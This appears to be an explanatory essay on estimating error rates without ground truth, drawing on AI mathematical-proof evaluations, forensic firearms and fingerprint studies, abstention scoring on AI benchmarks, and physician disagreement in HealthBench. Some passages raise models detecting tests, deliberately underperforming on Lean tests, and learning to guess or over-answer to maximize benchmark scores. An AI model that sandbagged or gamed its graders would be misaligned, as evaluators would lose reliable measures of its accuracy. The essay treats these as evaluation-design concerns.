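The human solution to Problem 3 was incomplete. The problem asked for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. Its contributors could prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ and suspected it holds up to 1/3. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including every p of the form 1/k, and found counterexamples for every p above 1/3 except 1/2 and 1. Since nobody had the full answer, the referees who passed ProofCouncil's solution were deciding how complete an answer had to be.

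A known proof helps a grader, mainly by showing where the difficulty lies. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) investigated why their system's internal critic had accepted the system's flawed solution to Problem 8. They gave the solution to GPT-5.5 Pro, which found the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. When they also gave it the human proof, it recommended major revisions. After they gave it the referees' reports, it agreed with high confidence that the solution had never proved its central claim. In this single case, the human proof improved the model's assessment but didn't fully correct it.

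An automated grader that has a reference proof can do quite well on less specialized mathematics. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), International Mathematical Olympiad medalists rescored 50 proofs that such a grader had marked out of seven. They gave 30 the same score and 20 a higher one, though most of the differences were small. They passed all 36 proofs that the grader had passed and two of the 14 that it had failed. The grader's errors were all on the harsh side, but ProofCouncil's critic erred in both directions. It was too lenient on Problem 8 and too harsh on Problem 3, where it rejected every version of a solution that the referees accepted. ProofCouncil's builders could not have corrected for these mistakes without the referees' verdicts.

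The referees' reports help explain why specialists were necessary. AI solutions tended to give meticulous detail for routine steps and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that didn't contain the result. Moskowitz reports that some correct solutions were so strange that they took hours to decipher. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, considered the difficulty of checking solutions one of the main findings.

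### The third batch

Results for a third batch came out on October 14, 2026. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, by then built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. Each problem was solved by at least one system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, of the other three entrants, MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege solved three, and Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model, solved none.

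About 30 experts again reviewed the anonymized solutions, but First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains that they now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes that this penalty makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation, and advises against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the rubric were new.

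That advice seems right, and it also applies to comparisons. According to First Proof's announcement, ProofCouncil solved two more problems than in the previous batch. That implies it solved seven in June, but the June verdicts show six. Ten problems is also a very small sample. By the Wilson formula, one failure in ten is compatible with an error rate from about 2% to 40%.

Unpublished problems protect a test against memorized solutions, but they only partly resemble research. Each problem is self-contained and is known to have a solution a few pages long. A mathematician doing research has no such assurance and may spend months trying to prove a false statement. The difficulty of a batch also depends on which problems people happen to contribute. Lauren Williams, another organizer, said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the unsolved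 problems in the second batch tended to be further from the existing literature.

A model could probably tell that it was being tested. The prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro introduced a "research-level math question" and told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. Examiners in Houston became more cautious when they spotted a mock case. Detection is less worrying here because a mathematician who wanted a proof might write much the same prompt. However, the results come from a model that was told to finish, and that instruction may discourage it from admitting that it can't find a proof.

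### Proofs that a computer can check

The referees have much less work if the AI system has to write its proof in a language such as Lean, in which every definition and step is explicit. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to follow the argument, and it doesn't have to resemble a human one.

This makes it possible to test AI on problems that no one has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the 652 open problems on a website devoted to the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean on a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other AIs solved none. Because the list was fixed in advance, the results include failures, unlike announcements of individual AI solutions, which Adamczewski and Bloom say supply "a numerator without a denominator". The 97% that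 GPT-6 Astra did not solve includes every problem on which the system ran out of money or had a good idea that it could not formalize, so it is not a rate of wrong answers.

Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check whether that statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) announced results on ten long-standing problems, and SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that mathematicians still had to make this check despite the Lean certificates.

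A small mistake in formalizing a true theorem can make the formal statement false. For example, the square root of 2 is irrational, which means that no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y². If someone leaves out "positive" when formalizing this claim, x = y = 0 is a counterexample, and Lean will correctly accept a disproof of the formal statement.

Slips like this can distort a count of successes far more than their frequency suggests, because a flawed statement is often much easier to settle than the intended one. Suppose 2% of 1,000 formalized open problems contain a slip that makes them trivial. If an AI system solves all 20 of those and 3% of the remaining 980, about 40% of its accepted solutions are to the wrong problem, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly.

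Something similar may have happened at Left to Solve, a website that lists 45,232 open problems and invites people to have their AI agents work on them. Press coverage on December 1 credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's blog post *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) says that thousands of mechanically accepted entries still need adjudication and that many have already turned out to address the wrong question. The post is hostile to the project and doesn't say how many entries had this problem, so it is better evidence of the type of error than of its rate.

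AI systems can also misread problems written in ordinary prose. Before First Proof, Schmitt and colleagues ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from working researchers, 21 of whom sent back reviews. No reviewer found a false proof among the outputs that claimed a solution, but two outputs had correctly solved an easier version of the problem. The researchers who had posed the problems noticed this, but the system's critic was unlikely to catch it because it read the question the same way as the proof's author.

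Experts can check a formal statement in far less time than they need to referee a 12-page proof, so they can assess more proofs written in Lean. The *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describe a contest that computers could only partly check. The contest posed formulas for mathematical constants and asked for proofs of them, but numerical tests work only on the formulas. Some correct submissions differed conceptually from the official solutions, as in First Proof, and the organizers had to check even the Lean entries for meaning as well as logic.

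Software can be checked in a similar way by running it against a set of tests, but the guarantee is weaker. A Lean proof covers every case of its statement, while a program that passes 100 tests may still fail on the next input.

A model that recognizes a Lean test might deliberately underperform, but it cannot get Lean's kernel to accept a false proof by writing persuasively, as it might with a tired referee. However, Lean tests cover only a narrow range of tasks. A medical recommendation or a literature review has no formal statement to prove, and even in mathematics Lean does not check whether a result is interesting or the exposition is readable.

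### Outcomes that arrive later

Outside mathematics, evaluators can ask questions that an experiment or a biopsy will answer. BrainBench, a test of predictions in neuroscience, uses completed experiments. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took abstracts of recent papers and made a second version of each with the same background and methods but different findings. The task was to pick the real abstract. The language models tested, all old by now, averaged about 81% correct, and 171 neuroscientists averaged about 63%.

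The test did not need a panel to decide which abstract was right, and a panel of these same experts would have chosen the wrong one more than a third of the time. The answer key is still only as reliable as the published findings, some of which fail to replicate. The format is also remote from real use. A scientist planning an experiment doesn't have two finished abstracts to choose between, and the researchers measured which version of the text each model predicted better instead of asking it to choose. That measurement does leave a model little room to behave differently because it is being tested.

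A model tested on published results may have seen the answers in training. Recording its predictions before the outcome exists avoids this problem. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) applies this method to a program designed to identify growing fields of research early. Its developers sealed four lists of predictions on September 1, 2026, to be judged on the complete scientific literature of 2028. Sealing stops anyone from adjusting a prediction to fit the outcome. Five weeks after the lists were sealed, an audit found that none of them came from exactly the version of the program in the published benchmark, so the developers sealed a fifth list that did. The mismatch would have been easy to overlook if the results had been available at once.

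Waiting for outcomes takes time. The first results are due in early 2029, and a current language model tested on the same schedule would be long obsolete by then. Medical outcomes can arrive sooner, but biopsy results exist only for patients whose doctors ordered a biopsy. An outcome also shows only whether the conclusion was right, so a lucky guess scores as well as sound reasoning. Luck matters less over hundreds of predictions, but a single outcome is little evidence of whether the system should be trusted with the next case.

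### Judging a solution by what it makes possible

The remaining method needs neither a known answer to the question nor a formal proof. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) starts from the idea that a correct solution to a hard problem should contain a method that works on similar problems. The evaluator collects related questions with known answers and shows a language model the candidate solution as a worked example. The model then attempts the related questions. If there are m of them, the candidate's score is the average

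U(s) = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)/m,

where aᵢ is the model's accuracy on question i after reading solution s. Candidates that help more rank higher.

The study applied this to research-level mathematics problems, each with one solution by an expert and nine by language models. Using one open-weight model, the top-ranked solution was correct about 76% of the time, compared with 67% for a more usual automated grader. The ranking is useful for deciding which solutions an expert should read first, but 76% accuracy is much too low for it to serve as ground truth for an error rate.

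More computing power might narrow that gap, but a solution's usefulness is different from its correctness. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 failed as a proof, but its approach was right and an expert would have needed between two days and a week to repair it. A model that read it might well do better on related problems. The correct answers to Problem 7 were counterexamples to one claim and may not help with anything else. Research mathematics also requires an expert to write the related questions and decide which ones count as related. If models behave differently under test, the method has one advantage, because the system that wrote the solution never sees the related questions and so cannot prepare for them.

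## Inconclusive answers and abstentions

Forensic examiners may answer "inconclusive", and AI systems may decline to answer. Neither response makes a claim that could be false, so anyone calculating an error rate has to decide how to count it. In several forensic studies, this decision can raise the false-positive rate from below 1% to more than a third.

### Four scoring rules

Suppose examiners compare pairs of items from different sources and make d identifications, e inconclusive decisions and f eliminations. The identifications are false positives. Researchers have used or proposed four formulas for the false-positive rate:

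- Ignore the inconclusives: d/(d + f)
- Count them as correct: d/(d + e + f)
- Give half credit: (d + e/2)/(d + e + f)
- Count them as wrong: (d + e)/(d + e + f)

The false-negative rate works in the same way for pairs from one source, with false eliminations in place of false identifications.

Chapnick, Weller and colleagues (2020) had 76 firearms examiners compare 3D scans of cartridge cases on a computer. The examiners made 3 identifications, 254 inconclusive decisions and 436 eliminations in 693 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. The same decisions give a false-positive rate of 0.68% if we ignore the inconclusives, 0.43% if we count them as correct, 18.8% if we give them half credit and 37.1% if we count them as wrong. The choice of scoring method can therefore change the rate by a factor of 86.

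The choice of rule matters less for the 491 comparisons of cartridge cases from the same gun. Examiners made 453 identifications, 38 inconclusive decisions and no eliminations. The false-negative rate is therefore zero under the first two rules, 3.9% if inconclusives get half credit and 7.7% if they count as wrong.

Other studies show the same spread. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis*, give the counts for the FBI/Ames firearms study, and Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, give rates for the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* publishes its own counts. These are the false-positive rates under each rule:

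| Study | Ignored | Correct | Half credit | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapnick and colleagues, cartridge cases | 0.68% | 0.43% | 18.8% | 37.1% |
| *Validity*, cartridge cases | 0.87% | 0.56% | 18.5% | 36.4% |
| FBI/Ames, cartridge cases | 1.86% | 0.92% | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| FBI/Ames, bullets | 2.04% | 0.70% | 33.4% | 66.2% |
| FBI, fingerprints | 0.2% | 0.1% | 10% | 21% |

The rates published in the FBI studies are those in the "correct" column, the lowest in every row. That label is disputed. In a study of handwriting, 86 examiners made 3,713 decisions about samples by different writers, and in 114 of them wrongly attributed the samples to the same person, a rate of 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that keeping the inconclusives in the denominator amounts to counting them as correct. Without them the rate is 114 out of 3,166,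 or 3.6%. The study's researchers answered in *Reply to Kukucka* (Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues, 2022) that inconclusives are not counted as correct, because they add nothing to the rate of correct decisions.

When examiners can also answer "inconclusive", the error rate and the rate of correct answers no longer add up to 100%, so a low error rate does not imply a high rate of correct answers. Examiners in Chapnick's study wrongly identified 0.43% of the different-source pairs but correctly eliminated only 62.9%. A reader who sees only the first number will probably assume that examiners got the other 99.57% right.

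### What an inconclusive answer reveals

In Chapnick's study, 254 of the 292 inconclusive decisions concerned different-source pairs. The number would have been about 171 if same-source and different-source comparisons had been judged inconclusive at the same rate. We might expect roughly equal rates if "inconclusive" meant only that the marks were poor.

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a decision is by dividing the share of same-source pairs that receive it by the share of different-source pairs that receive it. For Chapnick's inconclusives, the ratio is 7.7% divided by 36.7%, or 0.21. An answer of "inconclusive" therefore multiplies the odds that the cartridge cases came from different guns by 4.7.

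In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 382 of 1,811 comparisons (21.1%). They did so for 35.9% of different-source pairs and 6.5% of same-source pairs, so an inconclusive answer was evidence that the cartridge cases came from different guns. It raised the odds of different sources for both types of pistol, by a factor of 3.2 for Berettas and about 56 for Hi-Points, which leave clearer marks. The Hi-Point figure is very uncertain because it depends on only three inconclusive answers to same-source pairs.

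Fingerprint examiners showed the opposite pattern, giving no definite answer more often when the prints matched. In Luby and Kadane's analysis of the 2011 study, this happened for 63% of same-source pairs and 29% of different-source pairs, including prints the examiners judged unusable. The test items may explain part of the contrast, because the researchers deliberately included poor latent prints, while the FBI/Ames bullets all came from one brand of ammunition.

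Laboratory policy is another cause. Some firearms laboratories, including the FBI's, do not let examiners eliminate a gun based on fine marks alone unless they have the gun. Examiners who follow such a rule in a study will answer "inconclusive" about bullets they can see are different. In court, prosecutors may present an inconclusive result as a sign of guilt, according to work that Luby and Kadane cite, although in the firearms studies it is evidence of innocence.

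### Are inconclusive answers errors?

Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich argue that the correct answer depends on how much information the test item carries. If a pair of bullets carries enough for a definite conclusion, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has made an error. If it doesn't, "inconclusive" is the only correct answer, and an identification is an error even if the bullets came from the same gun. On this view, a study needs an answer key that includes "inconclusive" as a third possible entry. Dror and Scurich suggest that a panel of experts could inspect the items beforehand, or that the organizers could use the participants' majority answer.

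Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2021), in *Forensic science and the principle of excluded middle*, reply that calling an inconclusive decision an error is a contradiction in terms. Two bullets either share a source or they do not, so there is no third state that the examiner could have missed. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* adds practical objections. A panel could mark a true identification as wrong, change its mind, or reach a definite conclusion that is false. These objections seem decisive against using a panel's judgments as the answer key, because firearms examiners disagree so much about non-matching sets that a different panel would often have produced a different key. But even if "error" is the wrong word, the objections don't refute Dror and Scurich's starting point, which is that an examiner who cannot decide about two plainly different bullets has failed at something.

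Hal Arkes and Jonathan Koehler hold that an inconclusive answer is a statement about the available evidence, and is neither correct nor incorrect because no ground truth applies to it. They oppose scoring it as either in an error rate. They describe examiners' decisions with signal detection theory, a model of how people make decisions from noisy evidence. In this model, examiners compare the similarity they perceive with a threshold. Albright (2022) explains in *How to make better forensic decisions* that an inconclusive option creates two thresholds. Examiners make an identification above the upper threshold and an elimination below the lower one, and answer "inconclusive" in between.

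The model also shows that, if inconclusives are left out, examiners can lower their error rate by moving the two thresholds further apart, without getting any better at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones. An examiner who identifies one of 100 matching pairs and answers "inconclusive" on the other 99 gets the same perfect score as one who identifies all 100. Leaving inconclusives out can also be far too harsh. Luby and Kadane separated out the FBI/Ames examiners who never eliminated a pair on fine marks. These examiners' only definite answers about different-source bullets were false identifications, so their false-positive rate is 100% if inconclusives are ignored and 0.4% if they are counted as correct.

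Heike Hofmann, Susan Vanderplas and Alicia Carriquiry propose different rates for different purposes. A laboratory assessing its staff can leave inconclusives out of the errors, since examiners are not to blame when a gun leaves poor marks. A court wants to know how often the whole process finds the truth, so an inconclusive counts against the process whatever its cause. They also suggest treating inconclusives as eliminations, because most inconclusives in American studies concern different-source pairs. In Chapnick's study, this fifth rule leaves the false-positive rate at 0.43% and raises the false-negative rate from zero to 7.7%.

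Hofmann and her colleagues assume that an honest "inconclusive" should be equally likely for matching and non-matching pairs. That is doubtful, because it may be easier to recognize that two sets of marks agree than to establish that they disagree. Their distinction between examiner and process is more useful and doesn't depend on that assumption. They also want courts to be told what share of identifications are wrong, though in a study that share depends on how many matching pairs the organizers include.

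Dorfman and Valliant accept that inconclusives in casework mostly reflect the limits of the material, but they worry that examiners may be more cautious when they know they are being tested. Dorfman and Valliant therefore call the inconclusives in such a test potential errors, and conclude only that the false-positive rate for FBI/Ames bullets lies between 0.70% and 66.2%. Their evidence includes the examiners' poor consistency. If examiners often change category when they see the same bullets again in a test, they may well choose different categories in casework than in a test.

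The false-positive rate reaches its upper limit only if examiners would have wrongly identified every different-source pair they called inconclusive. Of the 1,861 inconclusive answers for different-source bullets, examiners leaned towards identification in 268, were neutral in 848 and leaned towards elimination in 745. If just those 268 had become identifications in casework, the false-positive rate would have been 10.1%, still 14 times the published figure. Nobody knows how many of the 268 would have changed.

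Dorfman and Valliant also describe how a study could sort justified inconclusives from unjustified ones without a panel. A machine would measure the similarity of two bullets, and researchers would record how often each degree of similarity occurs for bullets from the same gun and for bullets from different guns. "Inconclusive" is the right answer when the measured similarity is not much more likely for one group than for the other, for instance when the likelihood ratio is below 8 in both directions, and is a mistake in procedure otherwise.

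In an early test on one type of mark from one model of gun, an algorithm needed no inconclusive category and made errors in 1.25% of comparisons. Examiners who looked at some of the same pairs answered "inconclusive" 28.2% of the time. By Dror and Scurich's reasoning, all those answers were errors, which would raise the examiners' error rate to 31.8%. Dorfman and Valliant hesitate to generalize from such a narrow test. The test does show that the marks contained information the examiners were not using, but it can't show that a person could have learned to use it.

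In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) make the most practical proposal, which is to assess conformance and performance separately instead of looking for a single error rate. Conformance is whether an examiner followed the method, and performance is how well the method distinguishes matching from non-matching pairs. An inconclusive answer conforms to the method if the written criteria called for it, and is inappropriate otherwise. When measuring performance, it is neither correct nor incorrect, and a study should report how often it occurs for each kind of pair.

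They illustrate the need for the full table with two hypothetical methods, each of which has a false-positive rate of 1% and a false-negative rate of 1%:

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 3, matching pairs | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method 3, non-matching pairs | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method 4, matching pairs | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method 4, non-matching pairs | 1% | 10% | 89% |

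An inconclusive answer from Method 3 multiplies the odds of different sources versus a common source by four, and one from Method 4 divides those odds by four. A juror who heard only the error rates could not tell the methods apart. The firearms and fingerprint studies differ from each other in much the same way as these two methods.

Publishing the whole table settles how to report inconclusives, but not whether any of them were justified. Swofford and colleagues rely on explicit criteria to judge that, and firearms examination lacks such criteria. Until a method has them, nobody can check whether an examiner's inconclusives were justified.

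### Separating the examiner from the item

The scoring rules other than Dror and Scurich's treat every inconclusive answer in a study alike. Luby and Kadane look instead at how the inconclusives are distributed. Suppose eight examiners judge the same four items, and a quarter of all their answers are inconclusive. If two examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the other six always decide, the inconclusives reflect the examiners. If all eight answer "inconclusive" on the same item and decide the other three, the inconclusives reflect the item, and any blame falls on whoever chose it.

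To place a real study between these extremes, Luby and Kadane calculate the share of inconclusive answers for each examiner and for each item. They then compare the variances of the two sets of shares:

r = examiner variance / (examiner variance + item variance)

In the example, r is 1 when two examiners give all the inconclusive answers and 0 when one item receives them all. Luby and Kadane count the fraction r of the inconclusives as failures:

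failure rate = (wrong definite answers + r × inconclusives) / all answers

Inconclusives count as correct when r is 0, count as wrong when r is 1, and get half credit when r is one half. Anyone who uses half credit is therefore in effect assuming that examiners and items vary equally.

Raw shares can mislead when examiners see different items. Some FBI/Ames participants judged only three same-source sets of bullets, and one of them might look indecisive just because those sets were hard. Luby and Kadane therefore also fit a logistic model of the kind that test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that examiner i gives a definite answer about item j is

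P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ + ζⱼ)))

where θᵢ is the examiner's tendency to decide and ζⱼ is how easy the item is to decide. If the two add up to 0, the chance of a definite answer is 50%, and if they add up to 2 it is 88%. The variances of θ and ζ then replace the raw variances in the formula for r.

| | Inconclusives correct | Inconclusives wrong | r (model) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, same source | 7.5% | 54.8% | 0.07 | 10.6% |
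| Fingerprints, different sources | 0.1% | 20.8% | 0.20 | 4.2% |
| Bullets, same source | 3.6% | 25.5% | 0.37 | 11.6% |
| Bullets, different sources | 0.8% | 58.3% | 0.87 | 50.7% |

Fingerprint examiners largely agreed about which pairs were too difficult to decide, so most of their inconclusive answers reflect the difficulty of the pairs. With different-source bullets, whether an answer was inconclusive depended mainly on the examiner. Some examiners in the firearms study never answered "inconclusive", and others did so more than 90% of the time. The bullet figures cover only examiners who made at least one elimination based on fine marks.

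The half-credit figures that Luby and Kadane report for fingerprints, 37% for same-source pairs and 14% for different-source pairs, do not follow from their formula. A half-credit figure must lie midway between the "correct" and "wrong" columns, which gives 31% and 10%. The reported figures seem to include fingerprints that examiners had judged unusable, which the table is supposed to exclude. With those included, examiners gave no definite answer for 1,590 of 5,543 different-source pairs. Half of 1,590, plus a few false positives, is 14% of 5,543. The same calculation for same-source pairs gives 37%.

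The variance ratio is a good way to find out where indecision comes from, but calling it a failure rate overstates what it measures. Two examiners may differ because one is too timid or because the other is too bold, and r is the same in both cases. The value of r also depends on the choice of items. If organizers choose pairs of nearly equal difficulty, the item variance shrinks and r rises, even though the examiners are no different. The model gives a failure rate of 99.5% on different-source pairs for examiners who never eliminated bullets based on fine marks, though some of them may have been following their laboratory's rules.

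Some variation also comes from neither the examiner nor the item. If every examiner answered "inconclusive" to a random quarter of the items, all examiners and all items would have nearly the same inconclusive rate, and r would depend on chance. Real examiners behave a little like this, since the FBI/Ames participants often changed their answers when they examined an item again. A study can separate this inconsistency from stable differences between examiners only if they judge the same items more than once.

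### When an AI system declines to answer

An AI system that responds "I don't know" is abstaining, like an examiner who answers "inconclusive". Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, abstains on 400 and gets 60 of the other 600 wrong. Its error rate is 6% of the questions or 10% of the answers. The first figure is how often a user who asks such a question will get a wrong answer, and the second is how often an answer from the system is wrong. A report should give both figures and the number of abstentions.

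Neither figure measures how the system would do if it had to answer every question. Its error rate would then be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on how it did on the other 400. An evaluator can narrow this range by asking those 400 questions again and requiring an answer. If most of the forced answers are wrong, the system was declining the right questions, but if most are right, it was too cautious and users were losing answers they could have had.

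Most benchmarks have reported only the share of correct answers, which counts an abstention the same as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this teaches models to guess, because a guess with any chance of being right has a positive expected score, while "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who select models by such scores will therefore prefer those that guess when unsure. Nearly all of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

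Two older OpenAI models illustrate the problem. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%. A ranking by correct answers puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong ones.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), then a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

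Benchmarks designed to measure factuality do take abstentions into account, but their formulas encourage different amounts of guessing. SimpleQA's main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers among all questions and the correct answers among those attempted. For c correct answers, a attempts and n questions, it simplifies to

F = 2c / (n + a)

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator, so guessing raises the score whenever p is greater than F/2. The system with 540 correct answers out of 600 attempts has an F of 0.675. Its score would rise, on average, if it answered any of the remaining 400 questions on which it had better than a 34% chance of being correct.

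AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis introduced in 2025, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. For the same system, that rate is 60 out of 460, or 13%, a third figure for the same 60 mistakes. First Proof's third batch similarly penalized wrong proofs but not admissions of failure.

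How bad a mistake is compared with an abstention depends on who uses the answer, so no formula can settle it. The case for penalizing mistakes heavily is strongest where only experts can recognize them. A patient can see that a system has declined to give a drug dose and can then ask a pharmacist, but a patient who receives a plausible wrong dose has no reason to ask. But how well a penalty works depends on how well the judges recognize wrong answers. If they overlook 40% of wrong answers, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns full marks 76% of the time. A model tuned to those verdicts would learn to answer when it should abstain.

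Evaluators also have to decide what counts as an abstention. A model may refuse, give a partial answer, or recommend a treatment and add that the patient should consult a doctor. The last is a definite answer with a caution. If it counts as an abstention, a system can protect its score by adding the caution to every answer. Evaluators should write down the rule before the judges see any answers.

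### When the judge cannot decide

An undecided judge presents a different problem from a model that abstains, because the model has given an answer to grade. That answer is usually right or wrong, but the study has not established which. Scoring it as correct or incorrect would treat the judge's uncertainty as evidence about the model's accuracy.

It is safest to report the error rate as a range. If judges find w of n answers wrong and cannot decide about u others, the error rate is at least w/n and at most (w + u)/n, assuming that their definite verdicts are right. With 10% found wrong and 15% undecided, the error rate is between 10% and 25%. Leaving out the undecided answers gives 10/85, or 11.8%, which is correct only if errors are as common among the undecided answers as among the rest. Counting each undecided answer as half an error gives 17.5%, which assumes that half of them are wrong.

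There is rarely a good reason to make either assumption. Judges may hesitate over wrong answers because they sense a problem they cannot locate, but they may also hesitate over correct answers that are unfamiliar, like some of the valid proofs in First Proof. The forensic studies show that the pattern can differ between fields, since inconclusive answers pointed to different sources with firearms but to a common source with fingerprints.

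The bounds are subject to sampling error. If the percentages come from 200 answers, the Wilson interval for the lower bound starts at 6.6% and the interval for the upper bound ends at 31.4%. Grading more answers will bring those figures closer to 10% and 25%, but only resolving the undecided cases will narrow the gap between the two bounds. Wide bounds can also make it impossible to tell which of two systems is more accurate, for example if one has an error rate between 10% and 25% and the other between 14% and 20%.

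Organizers can turn the bounds into an estimate by testing the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong. Suppose the judges catch 60% of the known wrong answers and are undecided about the rest, and they pass 90% of the known correct answers and are undecided about the rest. If the true error rate on the real answers is x, the judges will find 0.6x of them wrong. They found 10% wrong, so x is 16.7%. The undecided share should then be 0.4 × 16.7% + 0.1 × 83.3%, which is 15%, as observed. If the predicted and observed shares had differed, the known answers would probably have been too unlike the real ones to be useful.

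When several judges see the same answers, Luby and Kadane's comparison of variances helps researchers decide what to do next. If one judge accounts for most of the undecided verdicts, that judge may be working outside their field, and the answers should go to someone else. If all the judges hesitate over the same answers, replacing the judges is unlikely to help. They may need more time, or information that the study didn't give them, such as a patient's full history.

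Some questions have no settled answer. HLE-Verified, which re-examined the questions in a difficult AI benchmark, kept a separate category for items whose correctness its reviewers could not establish. An evaluator who removes such items from the denominator should report how many there were and have someone who does not know how the models answered decide which to remove. Otherwise, evaluators can too easily judge a question unanswerable after their own system gets it wrong.

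## Disagreement between experts

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to treat a child's fever. The chatbot recommends acetaminophen, 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every six hours, and adds that the parent can alternate it with ibuprofen. Of two pediatricians who grade the answer, one passes it and the other marks it wrong. We cannot tell from the grades alone who is right, and the best way to resolve the disagreement depends on why they disagreed.

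### Why experts disagree

One pediatrician may have made a slip. If she read "per kilogram" as "per pound", the dose would look more than twice as high as it is, and she would change her verdict when she reread the answer. Organizers can catch slips by asking judges to explain their verdicts and reread disputed answers. A third judge also helps, because two people seldom make the same slip.

The pediatricians may instead disagree about how serious a fault must be to count as an error. Both notice that the answer doesn't warn that many cold remedies also contain acetaminophen, so a parent could double the dose by accident. One calls the omission an error and the other calls it a minor fault. Adding judges would only show how many experts hold each view. It helps to agree on a written rule before grading starts, or to rate correctness and harm separately. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in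 *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, used separate ratings for a chatbot for pregnant women in India. Experts found serious correctness problems in two of 59 answers and serious safety problems in none.

Experts may also disagree because the question is ambiguous. The parent did not give the child's age. A pediatrician who pictures a five-year-old may pass the answer, while one who pictures a newborn will fail it, because a newborn with a fever needs urgent medical attention. Evaluators can fix this by adding the age to the question or by deciding in advance that a good answer must ask for it. In the Indian study, both seriously incorrect answers responded to questions that left out information. In one, the chatbot assumed a stage of pregnancy that the user never mentioned.

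Experts may disagree because their field has not settled the question. For example, alternating acetaminophen and ibuprofen may control a child's fever slightly better, but it also gives parents more chances to make a dosing mistake, and pediatricians disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Clarifying the question or asking a more senior expert will not resolve this. The evaluator can report the disagreement, or exclude the claim from the error rate and say so.

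One answer can cause all these disagreements at once, so a verdict of "wrong" alone is hard to interpret. Judges should mark the claim they object to and give a reason.

The best evidence on how much each cause matters comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and about 48,000 grading criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 grades the answers, and physicians checked its grading by judging whether a sample of answers met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes 60,896 of the physicians' judgments on 29,511 cases, most of which had two judges. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

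For some of the conversations, physicians also gave a separate group verdict on whether anything was uncertain. Judges disagreed on 28.0% of cases with missing information or ambiguous wording, 13.4% of cases where only the medicine itself was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty. The last two rates may be so close because physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty.

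Ambiguity is therefore worth fixing, but it explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how strict or lenient physicians are in general account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute most of the rest to noise in how physicians judge particular cases. That overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the quality of the answer, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad answers. No physician judged the same case twice, so they could not measure how often physicians make slips or change their minds. Both could be common. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at breast biopsies with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer) repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

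### Three measures of agreement

Percent agreement, the share of answers on which two judges give the same verdict, can be very misleading when errors are rare. Suppose two judges both flag 1% of answers as wrong, both pass 90% and split on the other 9%. Their agreement is 91%, but they agreed on only a tenth of the answers that either of them flagged. The error rate is 1% if both judges must flag an answer for it to count as wrong, and 10% if one is enough.

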